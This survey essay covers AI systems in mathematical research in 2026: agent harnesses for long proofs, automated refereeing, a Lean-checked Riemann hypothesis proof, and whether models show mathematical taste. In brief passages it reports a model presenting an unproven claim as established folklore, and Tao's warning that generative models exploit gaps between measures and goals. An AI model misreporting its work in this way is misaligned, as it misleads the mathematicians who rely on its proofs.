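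Failed attempts usually leave no record. For example, the topologists who contributed Problem 7 of First Proof's second batch tried for hours to extend a proof from loops to spheres before they looked for a counterexample. We know this only because First Proof asked its contributors to describe how hard their problems had been.

Specialists also know which steps in an argument are delicate. Problem 10 asked for an analogue of a theorem about groups that would apply to von Neumann algebras, which are systems of operators studied in analysis. The contributors, quoted by Abouzaid and colleagues, say experts know that not every argument about groups carries over to these algebras. An outsider might translate the proof line by line without noticing where it fails.

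This background knowledge helps explain how mathematicians can rely on proofs that have gaps. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that accepted proofs are often incomplete and contain many tacit assumptions and small mistakes. The standard explanation is that someone could, in principle, turn each one into a complete formal proof. In practice, readers who know the field fill in the gaps themselves.

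Human-written text also contains clues to where the difficulty lies. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls them "natural friction". An apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph that the author has clearly rewritten several times is a sign that the reader should slow down. Tao regards this friction as one of the main ways people in a field pass on their tacit knowledge. He reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he had annotated in frustration when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually he sought out these papers.

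### Can models work out what nobody wrote down?

Formalization is the best evidence that AI systems can supply what mathematicians leave unwritten. Lean accepts no gaps, so the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups had to supply every step that the original authors had left to the reader. The agents evidently could derive most of these steps, though at one point Axiom turned to two group theorists to repair the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

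Models also seem to have absorbed some of the experience of specialists. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers and got 70 proposed counterexamples and 55 proposed proofs. A new instance of the same model checked the counterexamples from the first two rounds. About 60% of those that passed were "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. Language models made these judgements, not specialists, so the figure is rough. Some of those lists are in books, but a model still has to choose which example to try.

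Some of the counterexamples were cases that the people who made the conjectures had probably meant to exclude but hadn't bothered to mention. One was a graph with a single vertex, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The models often listed changes to the conjecture that would rule out their own counterexample, which suggests that they could infer the unwritten condition even though they answered the question as written.

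Another danger is invented folklore. When a mathematician says a result is well known, somebody can usually explain it, but a model may say so when nobody can. On Problem 8, which was about matroids and tropical geometry, ProofCouncil treated a crucial claim as a known fact. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but it isn't in the literature and proving it would take substantial work.

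Models can make up for the missing record of failed attempts by producing their own, as with the unit distance problem. Jenne and colleagues passed the failed attempts from each round on to the next. The first round produced answers to 82 conjectures, the second to 26 more and the third to another 17. Later rounds also used stronger models, so we can't tell how much the earlier failures helped.

Expert advice doesn't always supply what a model lacks, either. In one of Liu's comparisons, GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in algebraic geometry, even with guidance from an expert. Pharos, a harness Liu helped develop, found one in 20 hours using the same model without human help. His earlier harness, Rethlas, includes short instruction files that describe mathematicians' habits, such as trying a simpler case first. Liu expects such detailed instructions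 to become unnecessary as models improve, and Pharos already lacks several of its predecessor's components.

Collas (2026) writes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that training models on published papers and forums such as MathOverflow gave disappointing results, so AI companies commissioned new texts from mathematicians. He attributes this to unnamed practitioners and gives no figures. If this is true, the literature lacked something that models needed, but mathematicians could write at least some of it down when paid to.

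### Do models do worse in fields that rely on pictures?

An older paper, *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* (2025), found that models did better in algebra and analysis than in geometry and topology. But training in algebra often improved results in another field more than training in that field itself, which would be surprising if the main problem was a lack of knowledge specific to that field. In topology, the models also did worse on easier tasks than on harder ones.

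First Proof's second batch doesn't show the same pattern. The table gives the number of systems whose proofs passed in each field.

| Field | Systems that passed, out of four |
|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 4 |
| Computability theory | 3 |
| Discrete geometry | 3 |
| Algebraic combinatorics | 3 |
| Lattice theory | 2 (one system submitted nothing) |
| Discrete probability | 1 |
| Stochastic differential equations | 1 |
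| Metric geometry | 0 |
| Matroids and tropical geometry | 0 |
| Von Neumann algebras | 0 |

The topology problem was the only one that all four systems solved, and three solved the one about paper Möbius bands. None of these proofs included a figure, although the referees would have expected figures in both subjects. On the topology problem, ProofCouncil identified the shape of its counterexample as a sphere, which is how most topologists would have done it. GPT-5.5 Pro instead calculated the object's homology, an algebraic way of detecting holes. Both methods work, so solving the problem didn't require a picture.

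One problem per field is very little evidence, and a topology problem with a small counterexample may not need much intuition. A random sample would be better, but the 200 conjectures that Jenne and colleagues used included only one from symplectic geometry. Other results at least show that no broad field is closed to AI. The problems in First Proof's third batch ranged from geometry and topology to statistics, and each was solved by at least one system. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October results as covering most broad areas of mathematics. This coverage is weak evidence about relative difficulty without a count of the attempts in each area.

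Models are still poor at drawing. *MathVis* (2026), a test of mathematical figures, found that they often kept to symbols when the task called for a picture. Sometimes they drew all the requested parts but didn't arrange them in a way that helped with reasoning. A lack of visual training data could explain this, but the study didn't examine what the models were trained on. Together with the AI results in topology and on the six-dimensional sphere, this suggests that models can often prove geometric theorems without being able to draw them.

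The failures in the table have more to do with delicate steps than with pictures. On the von Neumann algebra problem, GPT-5.5 Pro had a coherent plan but didn't prove the main technical result it needed. On Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, it correctly identified the key point but got it wrong. Its proof needed a property to hold everywhere, but the theorem it cited gives that property only almost everywhere, meaning there can be negligible exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error hard to spot.

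Even this weakness may be temporary. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Ansatz later passed the von Neumann algebra problem and one labelled "Dilation", apparently Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry. No other system in the comparison had passed either problem. But language models graded the answers, and the human solutions had been public since June.

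### What readers still miss

Models have found many proofs without the folklore, pictures and failed attempts behind earlier work. Lacking these has hurt their explanations much more than their proofs. One referee wrote that GPT-5.5 Pro's correct solution to Problem 6 had the "conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Every technical detail in ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 was correct, but one referee found the overview of the strategy misleading at best and perhaps simply false.

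AI proofs also tend to put the detail in the wrong places. In one proof, the UCLA harness justified the step from (d − 1) − b to d − b − 1, while the hardest steps in AI proofs often got only a phrase such as "standard arguments". For a reader who relies on Tao's natural friction, this is worse than having no clues, because the extra detail marks steps that don't need it. Tao expects AI writing to improve, but warns that too much polish would also make a text hard to learn from, because difficult steps would look as easy as routine ones.

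AI systems now write better proofs, but they don't yet explain them equally well. First Proof reports that about a third of the solutions from ProofCouncil, the best system in the third batch, got negative average scores for exposition. Tao would like authors to describe their false starts and the insights that got them past these. An AI company could publish something similar from its model's records, but Tao notes that it's hard to see how current systems reach their results, especially proprietary ones.

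A single text can't suit every reader. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. For other parts, the reverse was true. A language model can answer each reader's questions, as a colleague would, so it might explain a proof better in conversation than in writing. But First Proof's referees graded only the written solutions.

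## Can AI agents sustain a research project for days or months?

AI agents have worked for up to five days on a single mathematical problem and solved it. The most important long project so far, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, took at least several weeks, with an expert mathematician guiding the work. There is much less evidence that agents can run a research programme, in which the goals change as the work shows what is worth pursuing.

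### Why length is hard for a model

A mathematician remembers last month's work, including much they never wrote down. A language model can attend only to what is in its context window, which has a fixed size. When the window fills up, the software running the agent replaces older text with a summary, which may leave out a detail that matters later.

A larger context window wouldn't solve the problem on its own. Liu says that even the strongest models lose track of their goal when several lines of work share one context, and that irrelevant text can mislead them. He therefore sees a harness as a way to give the model exactly what it needs at each step.

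Early errors also do more damage in a long project, and models are poor at catching their own. According to Liu, they tend to judge their own proofs correct, as human authors do, and asking them to check their work helps only a little.

Liu helped build all four systems described below, and he chose the cases. Most of his comparisons are between one long run of a harness and the same or a similar model in its web interface, where the model probably did far less computation. The systems are open source, so other people can test them.

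### Rethlas: an author and a referee

Rethlas uses one agent to write a proof and another to check it. The writing agent drafts a series of lemmas with their proofs, ending with the exact statement it had to prove. The checking agent lists critical errors and gaps and suggests repairs. They repeat this until the checking agent finds no critical errors or gaps.

The author keeps its memory from one round to the next, so it can build on partial progress and avoid repeating failed approaches. Each referee starts fresh and sees only the draft and its references, so the author's reasoning can't sway it. If several plans fail, the author looks for an obstacle they have in common and uses it to design new plans.

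Liu's team tried Rethlas on a question about algebraic groups, which are groups defined by polynomial equations. The mathematician Brian Conrad had suggested the question. If two maps of a certain kind into such a group become equivalent when you allow coordinates from a larger number system, were they already equivalent in the original one? Mathematicians had settled important special cases, but the general case wasn't in the literature. GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof. Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, proved in 44 minutes that the answer is yes, though Liu later found one flaw in the proof, a faulty citation of a survey.

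This design works less well for problems that need many lemmas. Rethlas follows one hypothesis at a time. In every round the author rereads the whole draft, including the proofs of lemmas when it needs only their statements. Adding more authors doesn't help, because two agents can't safely edit the same document at once.

### Danus: a shared graph of facts

Danus replaces the single draft with a graph. Each node is a fact, meaning a statement whose proof a referee has accepted, and the links show which facts depend on which. An agent can use a fact without reading its proof. If a fact turns out to be wrong, Danus removes it along with everything that depends on it.

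A main agent plans the work and gives each of three to nine workers a small problem. The main agent does no mathematics and can't add facts to the graph. Workers submit facts, and a fresh referee judges each one. Plans, examples and dead ends go into a separate shared memory, which the agents don't treat as established. A stronger model acts as an outside expert and gets a short summary of the project at most about once an hour.

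The five-day run was on the matroid problem from Ronnie Cheng's then unpublished paper. A matroid specifies which sets of objects count as independent, generalizing the idea of independent vectors. For matroids that come from vectors, geometry supplies an object called a tangent class. The task was to construct a similar class for every matroid and prove that it has certain properties.

GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress on this problem, and three runs of Rethlas produced drafts that its own referee rejected. Danus, with seven workers, solved it in about 50 hours of active work and consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times. It proved 3,157 facts and used 499 of them to prove the main theorem. Some chains of dependent facts were 54 links long.

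With that many facts, the referee has to be very reliable. If one in 1,000 accepted facts were wrong, a proof that needed 499 accepted facts would have about a 39% chance of containing an error. Liu reports that the referee in Danus occasionally accepted wrong proofs. He also found the system's papers hard to read quickly, because they compressed steps too much and used unusual notation.

### Pharos: larger steps for stronger models

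Stronger models made parts of Danus unnecessary. Small tasks of around ten minutes held these models back, so workers in Pharos spend an hour or two on each harder fact. Pharos also drops the outside expert. Its main addition is a route board, a file where the main agent records each approach, its progress and what to try next. Each worker sees only the notes for its own route, which is meant to prevent the confusion between lines of work that Liu describes.

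Pharos took 19 hours and 57 minutes to produce the new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture. The aim was an algebraic proof of a known criterion for when a geometric space contains rational curves, which are curves that simple formulas can trace out. The conjecture follows from that criterion. Pharos explored seven routes and split them into 30 smaller ones. The final proof combines two of the original seven routes and uses four of the 273 facts Pharos proved.

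The agents had no way of knowing in advance which four facts they would need, so the other 269 weren't necessarily a waste. But good advice can reduce the searching. When experts gave Pharos hints at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes.

### OSVerify: a stricter referee

OSVerify applies the same division of labour to refereeing. One agent breaks a proof into parts and lists possible errors, and another decides whether each one is real and how serious it is. The design relies on the finding that models are better at confirming errors than finding them.

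Its developers measured the benefit by running it on deliberately weak models and allowing it to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. Under that limit, it caught 58% of the invalid solutions to First Proof problems, or 62% after further training. Taking 16 votes from the same model caught 36%. A single judgement caught none, because the only way to stay within the limit was to pass every proof. Even the best version missed more than a third of the invalid proofs, although stronger models would presumably miss fewer.

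For stronger models, Liu gives individual cases rather than rates. Experts confirmed the mistakes OSVerify found in eleven OpenAI preprints, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another manuscript, about whether two constructions in representation theory agree, GPT-6 Pro wrote the proof and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired it, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the proof.

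A better referee can also replace some human guidance. The number theory manuscript that passed twelve AI reviews before OSVerify found an error was about the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for over 55 years. GPT-6 Astra alone had proved the conjecture only after many rounds of human guidance. Rethlas, using the same model with OSVerify as referee, found a correct proof without human guidance.

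The table lists Liu's estimates of typical running times and usage, measured as a share of the weekly limit on a Pro subscription. He warns that usage varies widely.

| System | Suitable for | Typical run | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethlas | Proofs with a simple structure | 1–5 hours | Not given |
| Rethlas with OSVerify | The same, with stricter checking | 1–5 hours | Under 20% of the weekly limit |
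| Danus or Pharos | Problems that need many lemmas | Not given | One weekly limit per 12 hours |
| OSVerify | Checking a paper or proof | 1–5 hours | Under 10% of the weekly limit |

The Hartshorne run fits these estimates, since it used less than two weekly limits.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge had prepared for this problem long before he worked with Claude. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he says that as a student he secretly planned to work on it decades later, so he tried to learn every tool that might be relevant.

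*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the announcement's timeline covers about six weeks, from a result by OpenAI on 6 October 2026 to the generalized Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. The generalized hypothesis makes the same claim about the functions that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. But Alpöge and Claude had already worked together on other mathematics before those six weeks. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises press coverage that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work.

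Alpöge says he set the direction. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that both appeared in a simplified setting, and he found the right analogue for the real problem. From then on, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

His main example involves an argument by Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The argument limits how many points lie on a curve by finding a function that is zero several times over at each of them. If the function has at most D zeros in total, counting repeats, and at least m at each of N points, then N is at most D/m. Repeated zeros are therefore very useful, but they are hard to imitate with whole numbers, because detecting one normally involves a derivative and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

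Claude suggested imitating the repetition with theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form (a highly symmetric function, such as a modular form) into another. For a weighted count of prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of such moments.

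This is the account of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also concludes that the result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the most successful individual at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of that success comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power.

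### Checked in a day, but not yet understood

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking a major proof usually takes months, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified this one the day after its release.

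They confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid proof. Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

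Alpöge didn't manage to produce a readable version. He first said that the written proof ran to over 250,000 pages and that posting it would be inappropriate. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. That is four times the length of the classification of finite simple groups. Alpöge's short note didn't help much, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that the Lean proof was the only reason to take it seriously.

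Other people and other copies of Claude soon made progress on this. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 300,000 lines, with a compact edition of 76,000. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks, so the original was more than fifty times as long as it needed to be. Like the unused facts in the Danus and Pharos runs, this suggests that agents find it easier to produce correct mathematics than to work out which parts of it they need.

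Rubinstein also directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists a later 45-page outline and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that states which steps are assumed without proof. McBurnett adds that within ten days Axiom had extended the method to families of number fields, assuming three published theorems are correct.

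People's long projects can fail too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for more than a decade. About ninety people and their coding agents formalized it and found 293 statements that were false as printed. According to McBurnett, they also showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. A strict referee early on might have saved Masullo years of work.

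### A long run or a research programme?

In a long run, agents can change their approach, but the goal is fixed at the start. Danus declares success when the original statement enters its graph, and the draft that Rethlas writes must end with the theorem in its original wording. A research programme is closer to the way Michael Atiyah described working, where the questions emerge along the way.

The counterexample that Rethlas found in just under five hours shows the difference. Rethlas had to decide whether certain polynomials attached to matroids always have only real roots. It found one that doesn't, and stopped. Cheng and Liu then turned its construction into a general method, explained it geometrically and used it to show that the polynomials' coefficients needn't even rise and then fall. This refuted both the original conjecture and a second one, which the agent hadn't connected to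 its construction.

The goals changed during a project in which A. Shelley and H. Bosch used Pharos to study two problems, one about networks of shortest paths and one about a kind of billiards. Pharos first failed to improve Shelley's construction. After they gave it a paper by Bosch, it improved his bound from faster than exponential to exponential in about an hour. Bosch then suggested that the two problems might have a common framework, and within another hour Pharos had written a manuscript that unified them. Finally, Pharos sharpened the bounds at their request.

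Claude Fable 5.1 had failed to find a common framework on its own. Pharos produced the definition that made the framework possible, but a person suggested looking for it. The agent's runs were short, and Shelley and Bosch turned them into a longer project. They then spent several days simplifying the proof with Claude Fable.

An earlier attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of an agent changing its own aims. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself check its approaches. The people involved did little more than encourage it. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new result about how many of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Recognising that an unplanned result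 is worth publishing is a small part of running a research programme.

In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the final goal had been the same since Alpöge's student days, while the intermediate goals changed. Alpöge chose which toy setting to study and where to apply its ideas, and Claude contributed many of the later ideas. An agent working alone would have had to decide that the toy setting was worth the time.

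## Can AI systems tell which questions and results matter?

Language models can predict fairly well which existing theorems mathematicians will single out. There is much less evidence that they can come up with important questions of their own, which an agent would have to do to run a research programme.

### What mathematicians mean by taste

Mathematicians call this kind of judgement taste. Poincaré, in *L'Invention Mathématique*, put it at the centre of discovery. He wrote that anyone can make new combinations of known ideas, but there are infinitely many and most are worthless. For him, inventing meant choosing the few that reveal a kinship between facts previously thought unrelated. He found one such kinship as he boarded an omnibus in Coutances, when he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define a new class of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry.

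Poincaré thought that the unconscious mind may form a great many combinations of ideas, but that a feeling for beauty lets only the harmonious ones reach consciousness. He doubted that a machine could act as this "sieve", because people feel the rules and can hardly state them. He also noticed that when a sudden idea of his turned out to be false, it would usually have been elegant if true. The feeling could therefore mislead him, and he still had to check his ideas.

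The number theorist G. H. Hardy wanted theorems to be serious as well as beautiful. A serious theorem connects significant ideas, and he looked for generality and depth. Apart from trivial cases, 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). Hardy thought this fact was fine for a puzzle column but of little interest to a mathematician, because it doesn't generalise. He also didn't equate depth with difficulty, since a superficial theorem can be very hard to prove.

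Tao's *What is good mathematics?* lists 21 qualities that a piece of mathematics can have, including rigour, usefulness, elegance and good taste in choosing goals. Tao saw no obvious way to rank them, and thought the right priorities depend on the state of a field. For example, one field may need a theory to organise its results, while another has many conjectures but no progress on them.

Tao's main example is the history of a theorem about evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers. An earlier result, van der Waerden's theorem, is that if you colour the whole numbers with finitely many colours, some colour contains such sequences of any length. Erdős and Turán had the taste, as Tao puts it, to ask for better numerical bounds, which led them to conjecture that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers has such sequences. About four decades later, Endre Szemerédi's proof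 introduced a lemma about large networks that turned out to have a great many other uses.

### How far do experts agree?

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) measured agreement using choices mathematicians had already made. In Mathlib, these choices were which theorems contributors listed as a file's main results, which appeared on curated lists such as "100 theorems", and which had names. Gangloff described each theorem by features such as the length of its statement and proof, then estimated how much weight each group of people gave to each feature.

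A single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of each group's predictive signal. It gave higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several subfields. These features are close to what Hardy called depth and Poincaré called kinship between distant facts. Giving each subfield its own weights didn't improve the predictions. That doesn't refute Tao's view that fields have different needs, because the features can't capture whether a field needs a theory or a counterexample.

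People can share criteria and still choose different theorems. Any two of the three groups had only 3% to 10% of their combined theorems in common, partly because the groups serve different purposes. In a separate collection of 20,144 papers, individual authors also had small but stable preferences about which results to state in their introductions.

Expert opinion about what matters also changes. *The Erdos Paradox* (2018) says that Erdős's methods and results seemed marginal in the twentieth century but have become central in the twenty-first, partly because of computer science. The *Annals of Mathematics* now publishes combinatorics, and people win Fields Medals for solving the kind of problems he liked.

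### Can a model predict what experts will value?

Gangloff also asked a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to rate how significant each Mathlib theorem was. For a pair of theorems, only one of which people singled out, the table gives the probability that each method ranks that one higher. Random guessing would give 0.50.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the theorem and proof | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
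| Language model, shown the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Both together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Adding data on how often later theorems used a result made no difference. Much of what people single out can therefore be identified as soon as someone has proved it. When the language model could also read the proof, it did as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model's knowledge of what mathematicians teach and survey. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

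The predictions were weaker for the choices that a researcher has to make:

- **Later citations.** Within a paper, the features and the model together scored 0.60 at predicting which results later papers would cite. The type of result and whether the authors had stated it in their introduction scored 0.63.
- **Close variants.** Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of 1,467 theorems. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance.
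- **Definitions.** The features scored 0.61 at picking out a file's main definitions and the language model 0.55, while later use scored 0.68. People seem to value a definition for what it makes possible, which is hard to see in advance.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to make such judgements. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair having clearly more citations than the other. The model read the titles and abstracts of both papers and was rewarded for picking the more cited one. In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more cited paper whichever order the two were shown in, so random guessing would score about 25%.

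Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics papers from 79.9% to 89.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84.8% without this training. On papers from 2025, after the training period, training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.5%. A much smaller trained model scored 89.4% on the 2025 papers, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

These are good results for a prediction made from an abstract. But citation counts also depend on how fashionable a topic is, and telling a much-cited paper from a little-cited one is easier than choosing between two promising projects. Tong and colleagues then used their predictor as the reward for training a model to propose research ideas. An ensemble of evaluators rated its ideas above the untrained model's, but nobody yet knows whether they lead to well-cited papers.

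### Can a model propose good questions?

A model that chooses its own questions may confuse importance with difficulty. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate school contest problems for interest and difficulty, and gave 12 language models the same task. The models' average interest ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's ratings. When the people were split into two halves, one half's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

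For a typical person, though, difficulty accounted for only 47% of the variation in interest, compared with 90% or more for reasoning models. The models thus showed the confusion Hardy warned against. The study used only 18 problems and models from 2025 or earlier, so its results may not hold for current models or for research problems.

In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) had agents propose research conjectures. Each agent started from one of 30 published papers and had $7 to spend. Half of the agents had to build a graph of related theorems, recording what changed from each theorem to the next, such as a weaker assumption or a broader setting. The others could work as they liked. All the agents used Claude Opus 5.5.

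One of the papers was about Wythoff Nim, a game in which players take tokens from two piles. It proved that if you relabel finitely many positions as wins or losses, the pattern of losing positions eventually just shifts by a whole number. Both agents tried to extend this result to a family of related games and found that whole-number shifts didn't work there. The unconstrained agent went back to the original game and proposed a refinement. The other agent followed references to an older theorem with fractional shifts and proposed a conjecture covering both theorems.

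Three language models compared the two conjectures for each paper. They preferred the graph-building agent's in 50 of 90 comparisons and the other agent's in 29, with 11 ties. The preference isn't statistically significant when each paper is counted once. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers, and who didn't know which agent had produced which conjecture, preferred the graph-building agent's for eight of them. The mathematician agreed with the majority of the models on nine of the 12, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

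The language models rated the graph-building agents' conjectures as more significant but less plausible. Nobody has proved any of the conjectures, so the experiment measures how promising they look. It also compares two ways of using the same model, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a mathematician.

People chose the problems in the best-known AI results, including the eight from 2026 compared earlier. Mishra and colleagues make the same point about older computer-assisted discoveries, such as AlphaEvolve's improved bound on how many spheres can touch a central one. Choosing the Riemann hypothesis doesn't require judging which problems matter, because mathematicians have called it important for over a century.

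### Tao's five stages

Mathematicians could once leave much of this judgement implicit. In his 2026 congress essay, Tao lists goals such as solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world and training the next generation. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique, which other people then learned, taught and applied elsewhere. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable measure of progress on the other goals.

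Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Tao expects AI to have this effect on mathematics for two reasons. Generative models optimise for output that looks satisfactory, so they are unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is meant to measure. AI companies also have financial incentives to pursue achievements they can quote and benchmark.

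Klowden and Tao point out that rigorous proofs used to take so much work that people mostly attempted problems the community found interesting, and nobody had to define "interesting". When proofs are easy to produce, the effort required no longer filters out uninteresting problems.

Tao's essay starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and repairs it each time it fails. This gives five stages:

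1. **Proof generation.** Someone, or some system, produces a proof. On its own, this goal also rewards wrong proofs.
2. **Verification.** People or programs check it. A correct proof may still be unintelligible.
3. **Exposition.** Someone explains it clearly. Readers may still ignore it.
4. **Acceptance.** Other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work.
5. **Absorption into standard theory.** Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find the right proof to replace the first one, and teach it from textbooks.

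Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. AI models also depend on it, because they learned from theories that mathematicians had already organised in this way.

Two of the results from 2026 have got to different points:

| Stage | Unit distances (May) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Experts checked the proof | Lean checked it |
| Exposition | Mathematicians published a shorter proof | Partial guides that assume some steps |
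| Acceptance | Mathematicians have reused the method | Axiom has extended the method |
| Absorption | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

If AI speeds up the first stages most, unfinished work will pile up before the later ones. Tao calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results. As a rule of thumb, he says authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

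He also thinks absorption is the stage AI can speed up least. That may be too pessimistic about some of the work. Finding a better proof is part of absorption, and Anthropic had a much shorter version of the Riemann proof within a week. The community still has to decide what to teach, though.

### Does a proof count if nobody understands it?

Philosophers had this argument long before the Riemann proof. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, traces it to Wittgenstein, who held that a proof must have a form that people can recognise and reproduce. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could realistically read. In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could settle any properly stated problem. He argued that knowing a theorem is true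 isn't enough, because proofs also carry methods, distinctions and connections to other problems.

De Toffoli and Duede apply a similar standard to the Riemann proof. They want a proof to be intelligible and shareable, and to give people insight. They argue that an intelligible proof lets readers check a theorem without trusting anyone else. Weinreich goes further and says that papers produced without human understanding have little mathematical value, even when they prove important propositions.

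Yates treats the hypothesis as proved and calls this perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, is less sure what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from before AI and that the institute hadn't decided, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

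Mathematicians can use a checked proof even if they don't understand it. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that a fast test for prime numbers never fails if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. A Lean proof of the hypothesis would make that result unconditional, along with other theorems that assume the hypothesis, even if nobody could follow the proof. That would be hard to explain if the proof gave mathematicians no knowledge.

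The argument about trust is also weaker than it looks, because De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians in practice rely on one another outside their own specialties. For example, few people have checked the whole classification of finite simple groups. Someone who runs the Lean proof through several independent checkers may have to take less on trust than someone who cites the classification.

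Their point about insight is much stronger. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying of the hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A mathematician who wants to adapt the argument needs to know which parts are essential to it. AI systems can sometimes adapt a proof without any person understanding it, as Axiom's extension suggests, but then people learn only more facts. *From Solvers to Research* reports Maryna Viazovska's view that the value of mathematics lies in asking meaningful questions and understanding the answers.

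If the Riemann hypothesis had a Lean proof that nobody understood, it would seem clearer to call the hypothesis proved but not yet understood than to call it unproved. If the definition of proof required insight, the Lean proof might not count as a proof until somebody wrote a good explanation months later, even though the evidence for the theorem hadn't changed.

Only evidence can settle whether explanation will follow, but the early record is encouraging. Quanta Magazine reported on 19 October that experts had unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof, 13 days after its release. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* says that researchers adapted the unit distance argument within a week and disproved another major conjecture. The four-colour theorem is a warning, though, because fifty years after it was proved, it still has no proof that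 people can check without a computer. Klowden and Tao describe how mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs by agreeing on new standards, such as code that others can rerun.

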